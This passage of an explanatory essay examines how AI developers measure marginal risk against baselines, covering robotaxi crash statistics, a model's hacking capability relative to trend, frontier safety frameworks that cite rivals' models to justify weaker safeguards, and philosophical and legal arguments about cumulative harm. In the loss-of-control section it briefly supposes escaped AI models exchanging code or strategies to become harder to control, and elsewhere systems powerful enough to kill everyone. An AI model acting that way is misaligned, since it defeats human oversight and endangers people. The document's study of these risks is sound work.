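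What that result means depends on which drivers the robotaxis are compared with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose a sober, experienced taxi driver has half as many injury crashes as the average driver. If the 82% reduction is relative to the average, robotaxis would have 18 injury crashes for every 100 by average drivers and every 50 by such taxi drivers, so the reduction relative to the taxi driver would be 64%. The average driver is a reasonable baseline for a regulator if robotaxis replace ordinary driving. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human taxi would learn more from the comparison with the taxi driver.

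The human baseline must also cover the same kinds of road as the robotaxi. In an invented example, human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways. A robotaxi that drives only on city streets and has 82% fewer crashes than humans there has 0.72 per million miles. If an analyst compares it with human drivers whose miles are split evenly between the two kinds of road, the human rate is 2.5 and the reduction appears to be only 71%. Comparing a fleet that often uses freeways with human driving on city streets would instead overstate the reduction. Fortune reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway trips nationwide in November 2026, after California barred its cars from freeways. An average that includes earlier freeway miles may therefore need a different baseline from the trips Waymo offers now.

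People do not report every crash to the police, while a company can record every collision its cars have. If human drivers had 50 unreported injury crashes for every 100 reported ones, the true comparison would be 18 to 150, a reduction of 88%. A baseline made only from police reports would then understate Waymo's advantage, but correcting for too many unreported crashes would overstate it.

None of these adjustments comes close to reversing the result. Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers only if the human crash rate were less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate. The fraud example is far more sensitive to error, because firm A's 10 frauds are the difference between 250 and 260. A 4% error in the baseline could account for all of them.

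One way to test for a bad baseline is to look at crashes that the new technology should not affect much. When another driver runs into a car waiting at a red light, the skill of the waiting car's driver makes little difference. If Waymo's cars had 82% fewer of those crashes as well, the human figures would probably come from more dangerous roads or from a different way of counting crashes. An independent analyst should run this test, since Waymo has an interest in the comparison.

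Injury crashes are also common enough for a useful comparison, unlike deaths. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average driving would produce only about three deaths over the distance Waymo analyzed. One death more or less would change the comparison considerably.

Crashes per mile also don't measure how many injuries the service prevents in a city, because some passengers would not otherwise have gone by car. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train trip could increase injuries, even though the robotaxi is much safer than a human driver. The baseline for estimating injuries prevented is the trips people would have made without robotaxis.

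### Seven months ahead of trend

A past trend can also serve as a baseline. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

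An analyst can estimate how far a new model is ahead of the trend by plotting earlier models' scores against their release dates and extending the line. Suppose the best score on a hacking test had been rising by two points a month, and the extended line gave a score of 50 for April. A model that scored 64 in April would be seven months ahead of the trend, because the line reaches 64 in November.

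This baseline includes the progress that people already expected from AI. It helps determine whether a model is a surprise and whether defenders have less time to prepare than they thought. It does not measure how dangerous the model is, because a model on the trend line would have an increment of zero even if the trend was alarming.

Converting a lead of several months into an amount of harm requires further assumptions. Firm A's tool would add 30 frauds a year if it were the only one. If an equivalent tool would otherwise have appeared seven months later, and the frauds were spread evenly over the year, firm A's early release would add 17 or 18 in total. If no equivalent tool would ever have appeared, the tool would add 30 every year.

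The same approach could produce the estimate that 220 frauds would have occurred without either tool. If fraud had been growing by 10% a year, an analyst would expect last year's 200 frauds to rise to 220. But if older AI tools had caused part of that growth, the trend would include their effect, and 220 would not be an estimate of fraud without AI.

To test a trend, an analyst can hide the most recent results and see how well the older ones predict them. If earlier models were often six months ahead of or behind the trend, a seven-month lead is not remarkable. If later models return to the old trend, Mythos Preview was an exception, but if they stay above it, progress had probably sped up and the old trend was too low a baseline for them.

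## The argument that a rival's model already poses the risk

Some developers treat a rival's model as a reason to weaken their own safeguards, as well as a baseline for measuring risk. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rival offers a model with the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards.
2. People who would misuse our model would use the rival's if they could not use ours.
3. Weakening our safeguards would therefore add little risk.
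4. We may therefore weaken them.

Suppose firm B has released its tool without safeguards and firm A has released its own with them, so the country has 253 frauds a year. Removing firm A's safeguards would add 7 frauds a year, because some of the swindlers whom firm A turns away do not switch to firm B's tool. If all of them switched and committed the same frauds, firm A's safeguards would prevent none.

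The fourth step also assumes that 7 more frauds are acceptable. Firm A might defend that assumption by arguing, for example, that its safeguards turn away honest customers, but the existence of firm B's tool does not show that the extra frauds are acceptable.

### Who relies on it

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon and Microsoft don't go as far as the fourth step; they only describe baselines that include, or could include, other companies' models.

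Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning. Both held that strict safeguards on one model do little to reduce total risk when a similar model lacks them. Williams and colleagues suspect that competition matters too, since safeguards take time and money and a company that adopts them may fall behind. No framework mentioned this at the time, but an Anthropic executive did when the company rewrote its policy in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes the executive as telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

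This reasoning is unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They found a closer parallel in virus research, where people may think one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus. But governments regulate those laboratories strictly, so a careless laboratory cannot lower the standard for the rest.

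### OpenAI's conditions

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model that reaches the "High" or "Critical" level of a dangerous capability without comparable protection. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also meet these conditions:

- It judges that the change does "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
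- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so even a small change in probability matters. If the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people rises by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of deaths rises by five a year.

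OpenAI tracks a danger only if people could not cause the same harm without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. A rival's frontier model therefore cannot remove a danger from OpenAI's list, although it can affect how much protection the company requires.

Under another, looser part of the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This includes public evidence of how other developers protect their models. The framework does not explain how this should change the decision. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary safety review without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

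When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for regulators in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal, so the competitor clause may change.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's clause began as an exception for emergencies and later became part of its ordinary planning.

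| Version | What a competitor has to do | How Anthropic may respond |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Create an "extreme emergency", for example by recklessly building AI that is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting government authorities |
| October 2024, kept in May 2025 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
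| February 2026 onward | Nothing in particular | Decide without a promise to meet, by itself, the standards it recommends for the whole industry |

The reasoning also changed. In the 2023 example, Anthropic might need to move faster to stop the reckless developer, because AI would help defend the world against it. In the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards because, with the rival's model as the baseline, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

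Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added a collective action argument. The company had previously promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argued that if it stopped development to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

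Anthropic could argue that its safety research reduces risk by more than its models add, even if they add a lot. This argument doesn't depend on misusers switching to another model, but it is a claim about benefits and needs its own evidence. It supports staying in business more than it supports removing any particular safeguard, because a company can often keep a safeguard without giving up its research.

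In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. thezvi credits the company with announcing the change openly, but thinks the change broke promises that people had relied on and made future cooperation harder.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, puts some limits on using rivals as a baseline. If Anthropic decides that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must publish additional analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision,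 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision.

Under the policy, this kind of analysis accounts for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" implies that the rival's risk will remain whatever Anthropic does. But the policy also requires Anthropic to press for regulation, which could reduce that risk.

### Promises that depend on competitors

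Appendix A of the July policy contains three promises about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If other developers have such models or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make that kind of argument, it will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. It will also try hard to adopt any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and costs about the same, but will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

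These promises leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors have highly capable models, Anthropic is not far ahead, and one competitor is careful while the other is careless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the second does not apply because the careless competitor fails the test. One careless developer thus removes Anthropic's obligation to delay. Since April, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and the July version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement is a promise.

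Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold for automated research, basing this on expected progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A document about its newest model, dated November 9, placed that model below the threshold but described the assessment as uncertain.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI had similarly paused internal training and held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both companies were evidently able to delay some work despite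 competition, although these decisions do not show how long either could have delayed.

### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind makes this argument more cautiously. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether organizations across the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but the new version, quoted by Williams and colleagues, still says some safeguards have much less social value if other developers do not use them. Google DeepMind may also lower its security against theft if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

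The fraud example supports the general claim about social value. Suppose each firm's safeguards would stop the same 70% of the frauds that the tools make possible. This assumption gives the following totals:

| | Firm B uses safeguards | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses safeguards | 232 frauds | 253 frauds |
| Firm A does not | 253 frauds | 260 frauds |

Firm A's safeguards prevent 21 frauds a year if firm B also has safeguards, but only 7 if it doesn't. Google DeepMind is therefore right that a safeguard can do more good when others use it too, but 7 frauds a year may still be worth preventing.

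### Whether a firm can judge its rival

The first premise requires a firm to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues note that developers find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

A developer knows still less about other companies' models. It may have to rely on their publications, which can be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate a model's performance. Outsiders also cannot see some safeguards. For example, a company might block suspicious accounts without describing how it finds them. Companies can achieve similar protection by different methods, so a rival that lacks a particular safeguard is not necessarily careless.

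Mistakes about whether a rival has safeguards are harmful because a firm's own safeguards prevent the most harm when the rival has them too. Suppose firm A is 80% sure that firm B has none. Removing firm A's safeguards adds 7 frauds if it is right and 21 if it is wrong. The expected increase is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 21, or 9.8 frauds, which is 40% more than if firm A ignored the chance of being wrong.

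Firms also have a financial reason to overestimate the risk from their rivals' models. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation addresses this in principle, but Williams and colleagues found that no company's framework explained how the company would assess a competitor. Companies can help by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Open-weight models are easier to judge because any developer can download and test them, with or without their safeguards.

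### Whether misusers would switch

Even if a firm judges its rival correctly, people who want to misuse a model may not do what the second premise predicts. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when a firm lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable competitor's. They do not claim the list is complete.

First, misusers have to know that the competitor's model can help them. They may never have heard of it, or may not realize how dangerous it is. If a famous company removes its safeguards, people who would never have searched for an obscure alternative may learn that AI can help them.

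They must also be able to switch easily. Williams and colleagues think that switching is probably easy in most cases, but a large open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some technical skill. A swindler who can type a request into firm A's website might not be able to install firm B's model. So when firm B's model is open, firm A can be most confident about the first premise but has more reason to doubt the second, that switching is easy.

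The third condition, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely to hold, is that two models together give misusers no more help than one. They cite *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), which describes how someone can split up a harmful task. A capable model with safeguards does the difficult parts that look innocent, and a weaker model without safeguards does the openly malicious parts. In that case, the rival's model makes firm A's more dangerous instead of making it irrelevant.

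The fraud figures were based on the assumption that no fraud needed both tools. If another 6 frauds had been possible only with both, perhaps because firm A's tool wrote the script and firm B's cloned the voice, the total would have been 266. Compared with a world with only firm B's tool, firm A's release would have added 16 frauds instead of 10.

These conditions do not always defeat the argument. If a well-known model is free, easy to use and better than firm A's at everything a particular crime requires, firm A's safeguards against that crime probably prevent very little. The firm has to show this for each kind of misuse, because the best model for fraud may be useless for a cyberattack.

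### Accidents and loss of control

The second premise assumes that people are looking for a dangerous model, which is not true of people whom a chatbot harms by accident. Someone who receives bad medical advice from firm A's chatbot would not otherwise have sought equally bad advice from firm B's. Williams and colleagues cite psychological harm and help with suicide as further examples of risks that are likely to grow with the number of people exposed.

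Suppose firm A's chatbot has 40 million users and firm B's has 10 million. Each year a chatbot without safeguards seriously harms one user in a million, and one with safeguards harms one in 10 million. If only firm A has safeguards, its chatbot seriously harms 4 users a year and firm B's harms 10, for a total of 14. If firm A removes its safeguards because firm B already poses the risk, the total rises to 50.

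Firm A could reply that strict safeguards annoy people and drive them to firm B. This is a fair concern, because every user who leaves faces ten times the risk. But if half of firm A's users left, there would be 2 accidents among those who stayed and 30 among firm B's users. That total of 32 is still well below the 50 expected if firm A removed its safeguards. The totals would be equal only if all of firm A's users left.

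Loss of control follows a different calculation. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double the probability. If the chances are independent, the second model adds

*added risk = its own risk × (1 − risk from the first model)*

If two models each independently have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk, almost its full 1%. If the first model's chance were 90%, the second would add only 0.1 percentage points. A rival's recklessness therefore makes a firm's own contribution small only when the rival is already very likely to cause a catastrophe. Assuming independence may also be too optimistic, because several escaped models might exchange code or strategies and become harder to control.

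### The race to the bottom

A further objection applies even if firms judge each other perfectly. Williams and colleagues argue that using competitors as a baseline lets the least responsible developer set the standard for everyone. Once one company lowers its safeguards, the others can lower theirs to stay competitive.

If both firms start with safeguards, there are 232 frauds. Firm B removes its safeguards and adds 21. Firm A responds by removing its own and adds 7, which looks modest by comparison. Together they have added 28, and neither can undo most of the damage alone. If firm A restores its safeguards, it prevents only 7 frauds, so the rival baseline gives it little reason to go first. (The argument could also permit many small steps, each of them easy to overlook.)

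OpenAI's main reply is its promise to stay more protective than the other developer. If every developer kept this promise, none could drop below the others, so the race could happen only if at least one company ignored the rule. But the promise offers little protection once such a company exists. If firm B has no safeguards, firm A could weaken its own until they stopped 10% of frauds instead of 70% and still be more protective than firm B, but the total would rise from 253 to 259. Only the rule against a meaningful increase in risk could prevent that, and OpenAI has not defined "meaningful".

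Public acknowledgment is a more useful check, because other companies, journalists and legislators can challenge a decision they know about. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined it with a promise to press for regulation, which could raise the standard for everyone. Anthropic has kept both ideas, and now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is limited. This lets readers see both the absolute and the marginal risk. A company that published only the marginal risk could present a dangerous model as nearly harmless.

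Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a broader reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He accepts that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom, but thinks a careful company can start a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of them do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

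If this is right, a safeguard prevents more harm than the rival baseline suggests. Firm A prevents 7 frauds directly by keeping its safeguards, but if firm B follows its example, total frauds fall from 260 to 232. A calculation that holds firm B's behavior fixed leaves out 21 of the 28 frauds prevented.

Amodei also argues that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. This but-for claim, whose baseline is a world without Anthropic, is much harder to test than the effect of one safeguard. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, though it also has more influence over others. An estimate of Anthropic's effect would have to subtract the harm caused by that acceleration.

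### Five asbestos mines

If a company weakens its safeguards because of a rival, a court may also reject that excuse. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. None of the companies that run the mines takes precautions, and each can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had, because the other four mines would still have exposed him. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every company liable anyway.

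This case is overdetermined in the same way as the three small fires, any two of which were enough to burn down a house. One company's carelessness makes a difference only when exactly one other company is careless, but under Wright's test every mine is a cause, just as each fire was.

The example simplifies the medicine, since there is no known threshold at two mines. It fits AI best when several models contribute to one person's injury. Williams and colleagues suggest the case of sexual images made without the subject's consent, which someone might produce with more than one model.

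Most misuse would instead involve pre-emption, as in the Batman case. If a swindler used firm A's tool while firm B's was merely available, firm B's tool contributed nothing to the harm. A strict but-for test might still excuse firm A, but under Wright's test its tool was a cause and firm B's was not. A rival's model is therefore a weaker excuse when assigning responsibility for an injury than when forecasting total risk.

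Williams and colleagues add that a company takes a particular legal risk when it recognizes a danger, introduces safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor. Because it has already acknowledged the danger, it cannot easily argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Coal that somebody else would mine

American courts have examined a similar argument about coal. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), environmental groups challenged four federal leases in Wyoming that contained about two billion tons of coal. The bureau had to compare the environmental effects of issuing the leases with those of refusing. It concluded that national carbon emissions would be about the same either way, because power plants would burn the same amount of coal from somewhere else.

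The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this assumption of perfect substitution because the bureau had no evidence for it. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal, and coal from that region was cheap. Without that coal, coal prices would probably rise and power companies would use less coal. The court told the bureau to revise its analysis but left the leases in place.

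The court objected to the bureau's unsupported assumption that 100% of the coal would be replaced, but it did not require the bureau to assume that none would be. In the fraud example, 20 of the 30 frauds committed with firm A's tool would still happen with firm B's, so the substitution rate is two-thirds and firm A still adds 10 frauds. A developer who treats the existence of a substitute as proof that everyone would use it makes the same mistake as the bureau.

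The Supreme Court has since limited this kind of environmental review. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. An appeals court had faulted the responsible agency for not fully studying the effects of additional drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that courts must give agencies substantial deference and that an agency need not study the effects of projects separate from the one it is approving. The Court added that a flaw in the study does not automatically invalidate the approval.

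After *Seven County*, an agency has more freedom to leave out the effects of burning coal, since it could treat power plants as separate projects. A court would also be more reluctant to reject the agency's economic assumptions. But the agency's analysis must still be reasonable, so a court could probably still reject an unsupported claim of perfect substitution. Neither case binds an AI developer writing its own policy. *WildEarth* is relevant here for its economic reasoning, which *Seven County* did not change.

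### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general form of the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks the research should not happen, but correctly argues that someone equally able would take the job otherwise.

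Glover thought that consequences matter, so he did not dismiss the excuse. He contrasted the excuse with a principle he took from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie will prevail anyway. Glover worried that people who followed this principle strictly would care more about avoiding wrongdoing themselves than about what happened to others. If refusing the job would change nothing, he did not think the weapons alone gave the scientist a decisive reason to refuse.

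But he wanted people to count side effects before concluding that an act makes no difference. One person's choice can influence what others do, and their choices can influence still more people. The scientist's refusal might encourage colleagues to refuse, just as a developer's safeguards might encourage rivals to adopt them. The developer's argument treats the rival's conduct as fixed, so it leaves out this influence.

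Glover also discussed a different excuse, that an act's effect is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers lose as much food as before. Glover concluded that a person who causes a hundredth of a noticeable harm is responsible for a hundredth of it. By that reasoning, a developer whose weaker safeguards do not "meaningfully" increase the risk is still responsible for any small increase they cause.

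## When many small increases add up

A developer can measure its increment correctly, keep it small and still contribute to a large rise in total risk, because each release joins the baseline for the next. Suppose the regulator in the invented country permits any tool that adds no more than 20 frauds a year, and includes every tool already on sale in the baseline. The country now has 260 frauds a year. Ten more firms release tools one after another, and each tool adds 10. All ten pass, and the country ends up with 360 frauds a year, 140 more than it would have had without AI tools.

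Each company may reasonably judge its own contribution to risk to be small, and the overall rise may go unnoticed, especially if no regulator monitors the total. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that a shift toward post-AI baselines could cause it.

Some guidance already uses a moving baseline. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and only a simplified evaluation for those well below them. If the best closed model scores 60 on a test of dangerous skills this year and 90 next year, an open model that scores 70 would need an outside audit this year but only light checks next year. The lighter checks are reasonable if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But the closed model's safeguards may block that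 help, while users can strip the safeguards from the open one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm a model could do later.

### One percent at a time

If the limit is a percentage of the total risk, the permitted steps grow as the total does. Suppose ten developers each raise the total risk by 1% a month. One alone would raise it by about 13% in a year. Together they take 120 steps, and 1.01¹²⁰ is about 3.3, so the risk more than triples. After two years it is almost 11 times the original. The last step of the first year adds over three times as much risk as the first step did, although both count as 1%. If every step had instead added 1% of the original risk, the total after a year would be 2.2 times the original.

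A developer can also get a large increase approved by splitting it across several releases. One release that adds 30 frauds exceeds the regulator's limit of 20, but three releases that add 10 each all pass. A yearly limit for each firm would prevent this, but ten firms together could still add ten times that amount.

### Increments that do not add up to the total

A regulator can't always find the total harm by adding up the increments. The two fraud tools together add 40 frauds, but their increments of 10 each sum to only 20. The sum can also be too high. If all 40 frauds had needed both tools, each tool's increment would have been 40, and the sum would have been 80.

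The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a simpler case in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft. Many people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to wounded, thirsty men in a desert. While the cart has room, each pint poured in gives the men one more pint, so the increments add up to the total. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes a pint overflow. The fraud tools fall between these extremes, since the first adds 30 and the second adds 10.

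The gap between the increments and the total can be very large. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of making such a system safe. The first system decides the outcome, because a safe one would stop any dangerous one that came later.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
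|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

If each developer takes the other two as its baseline, each reports an increment of 2.88 percentage points. The three increments add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total. A limit of 5 points per developer would let all three proceed, but would stop any one of them if the other two did not exist.

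As in the earlier loss-of-control example, the gap almost disappears when the risks are small. If each developer had only a 1% chance of building the system, the total risk would be 2.67%, and each would add 0.88 percentage points, about a third of the total.

The example assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently, but in practice they use similar technology. If all three were certain to succeed or fail together, the total would be 72% and the third would add nothing. The example also leaves out competition. A third developer might make the other two hurry and take less care, in which case it would add more than 2.88 points.

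### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, divides a total so that the shares do add up. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages the results over every possible order:

*share of contributor i = average over all orders of [total with i and everyone before i − total with only those before i]*

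With two fraud tools there are two orders:

| Order of release | Added by firm A | Added by firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, then firm B | 30 | 10 |
| Firm B, then firm A | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

Only this formula has all the properties that Sempere (2019) lists in *Shapley values*. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, the actual order of arrival doesn't matter, and someone who never makes a difference gets nothing. Sempere imagines ten people who each publish a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the first copy does all the damage. If the damage is 10 million units, each person's Shapley value is 1 million, even though each person's increment is zero because the other nine would have published anyway.

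To calculate the shares, an analyst needs the total for every combination of contributors. Ten developers can form 1,024 combinations, and an analyst can observe at most one of them. The analyst also has to decide who counts as a contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination program. The charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that were all necessary. In the fraud example, an analyst could count the swindlers as a third contributor, since the tools cause no fraud without them. Each firm's share would then fall from 20 to about 8.

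Once people have agreed on the list of contributors, the Shapley value works well for dividing costs. The two firms would split the cost of the 40 frauds equally. Under market-share liability, which divides damages by sales, firm B would get part of the saving from firm A's safeguards. The Shapley value avoids this. Suppose the safeguards reduce the number of frauds firm A's tool adds from 30 to 9 if it arrives first, and from 10 to 3 if it arrives second. Firm A's share then falls from 20 frauds to 6. Firm B's rises from 20 to 27, because some swindlers whom firm A now turns away can succeed only with firm B's tool.

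The same figures can mislead a firm deciding what to do. Suppose firm A's tool also prevents 15 other harms a year, each as bad as a fraud. Withdrawing the tool would prevent only 10 frauds and allow the 15 other harms, leaving people worse off, yet the firm's share of 20 frauds suggests that it should withdraw the tool. Parfit accepts dividing a total into shares only when the average effect of an act equals its marginal effect, meaning the difference one more act makes. When they differ, he thinks people should go by the marginal effect.

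Sempere disagrees and argues that people who maximize their Shapley values will do more good overall. Suppose twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100 units, which needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 alone. Someone who looks only at increments stays with the project, because leaving would lose 100 and gain 10. The Shapley value of staying is only 5, so if everyone maximizes their Shapley value, they all leave and produce 200. This works if all twenty choose together, but if the other nineteen have already committed, one person who leaves for a higher Shapley value loses 100 units to gain 10. A firm choosing by itself, with its rival's tool already on sale, is in a similar position.

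### Acts that harm people together

Parfit had earlier proposed a different answer, that an act can be wrong even if its increment is zero. In 1984 he applied this to two simultaneous shots, either of which would have killed the victim. Each shot may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm the victim, meaning the smallest set such that the victim would have escaped the harm if none of the acts in it had been done. For the 20 frauds that either tool would have made possible, the set contains both releases, so neither firm could excuse itself by pointing to the other.

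One objection is that there may be no single smallest set. The worker in the five asbestos mines would have stayed healthy if any four of the companies had taken precautions, so there are five smallest sets, each leaving out a different company, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, also objects that under the test Parfit applies to single acts, even the set does not harm the victim. Petersson suggests that each act may be wrong because of its own tendency to cause the harm, whether or not the harm would have happened anyway. This is close to Wright's legal test, which also depends on an act's causal role rather than on whether it changed the outcome.

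By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. He now thought that moral judgments never need to appeal to what people do together, and that what someone ought to do depends on what they have reason to believe. If two gunmen know nothing of each other, each expects his own shot to kill, which is enough to condemn him. If they conspired, each made the other more likely to shoot. People who are almost sure that others will cause a harm anyway should still refrain if there is any chance that enough others will too, provided that refraining alone does not make things worse. Parfit also found that he could not say who belonged to a group without first asking what each person's act did.

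Suppose one of the three developers thinks there is a 10% chance that the other two will stop. On this later view, its expected increment is 0.9 × 2.88 + 0.1 × 72, or about 9.8 percentage points, more than three times the figure it would report if it treated their plans as certain. A developer can do this calculation without deciding who belongs to a group.

But if each developer has good reason to be certain that the others will continue, the calculation gives 2.88 again, and each may go ahead. Parfit allowed that people can together produce a worse outcome than they could have, even if each does the best they can given what the others do. He thought only individuals make decisions and deserve blame. The three developers therefore need an agreement or a regulator to avoid that outcome.

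### Limiting the total

There are several ways to include the total in the decision. Suppose a third firm wants to release a tool that would raise the number of frauds from 260 to 270. Without the other two tools, it would raise the number from 220 to 250.

| Remedy | Example of a rule | Result for the third tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline year | Each tool by itself may add up to 35 frauds to the 220 | The firm may release it |
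| Cap on total risk | No release may take the total above 265 | The firm may not release it |
| Shared budget | AI tools may add 45 frauds between them | The firm may release it if the three firms together remove 5 frauds |
| Reporting both | A firm must publish its own increment and the combined increase | The firm may release it after publishing the figures 10 and 50 |

A fixed year stops the baseline from drifting, but it does not limit the number of tools. If a company tests each model by itself against the tools of 2021, the results do not measure the models' combined effect. To measure accumulation, an analyst has to compare the fixed baseline with a world that contains every model. Analysts who use the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* could keep its estimate of risk without language models and recalculate the risk with all available models each year.

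Companies have accepted limits on risk, but mostly for single models. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, write that 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The promise covers severe risks "posed by a model or system", so ten models could each stay below a threshold while their combined risk far exceeded it. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, add that the companies have largely defined the thresholds themselves.

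A cap on the total addresses accumulation most directly, but someone has to estimate the total. For catastrophes, estimating the total is much harder than comparing two systems. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty in the estimate. If an estimate of total frauds could be 20 too low, a regulator that wants to keep the true number below 280 must stop releases when the estimate reaches 260. If an estimate of catastrophic risk could be ten times too low, the regulator must stop releases when the estimate reaches a tenth of the limit.

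A simple cap also rewards whoever releases first, which could encourage firms to hurry. Firms A and B have used most of the room below 265, so a third firm with a much safer tool might have to wait while A's and B's tools stay on sale.

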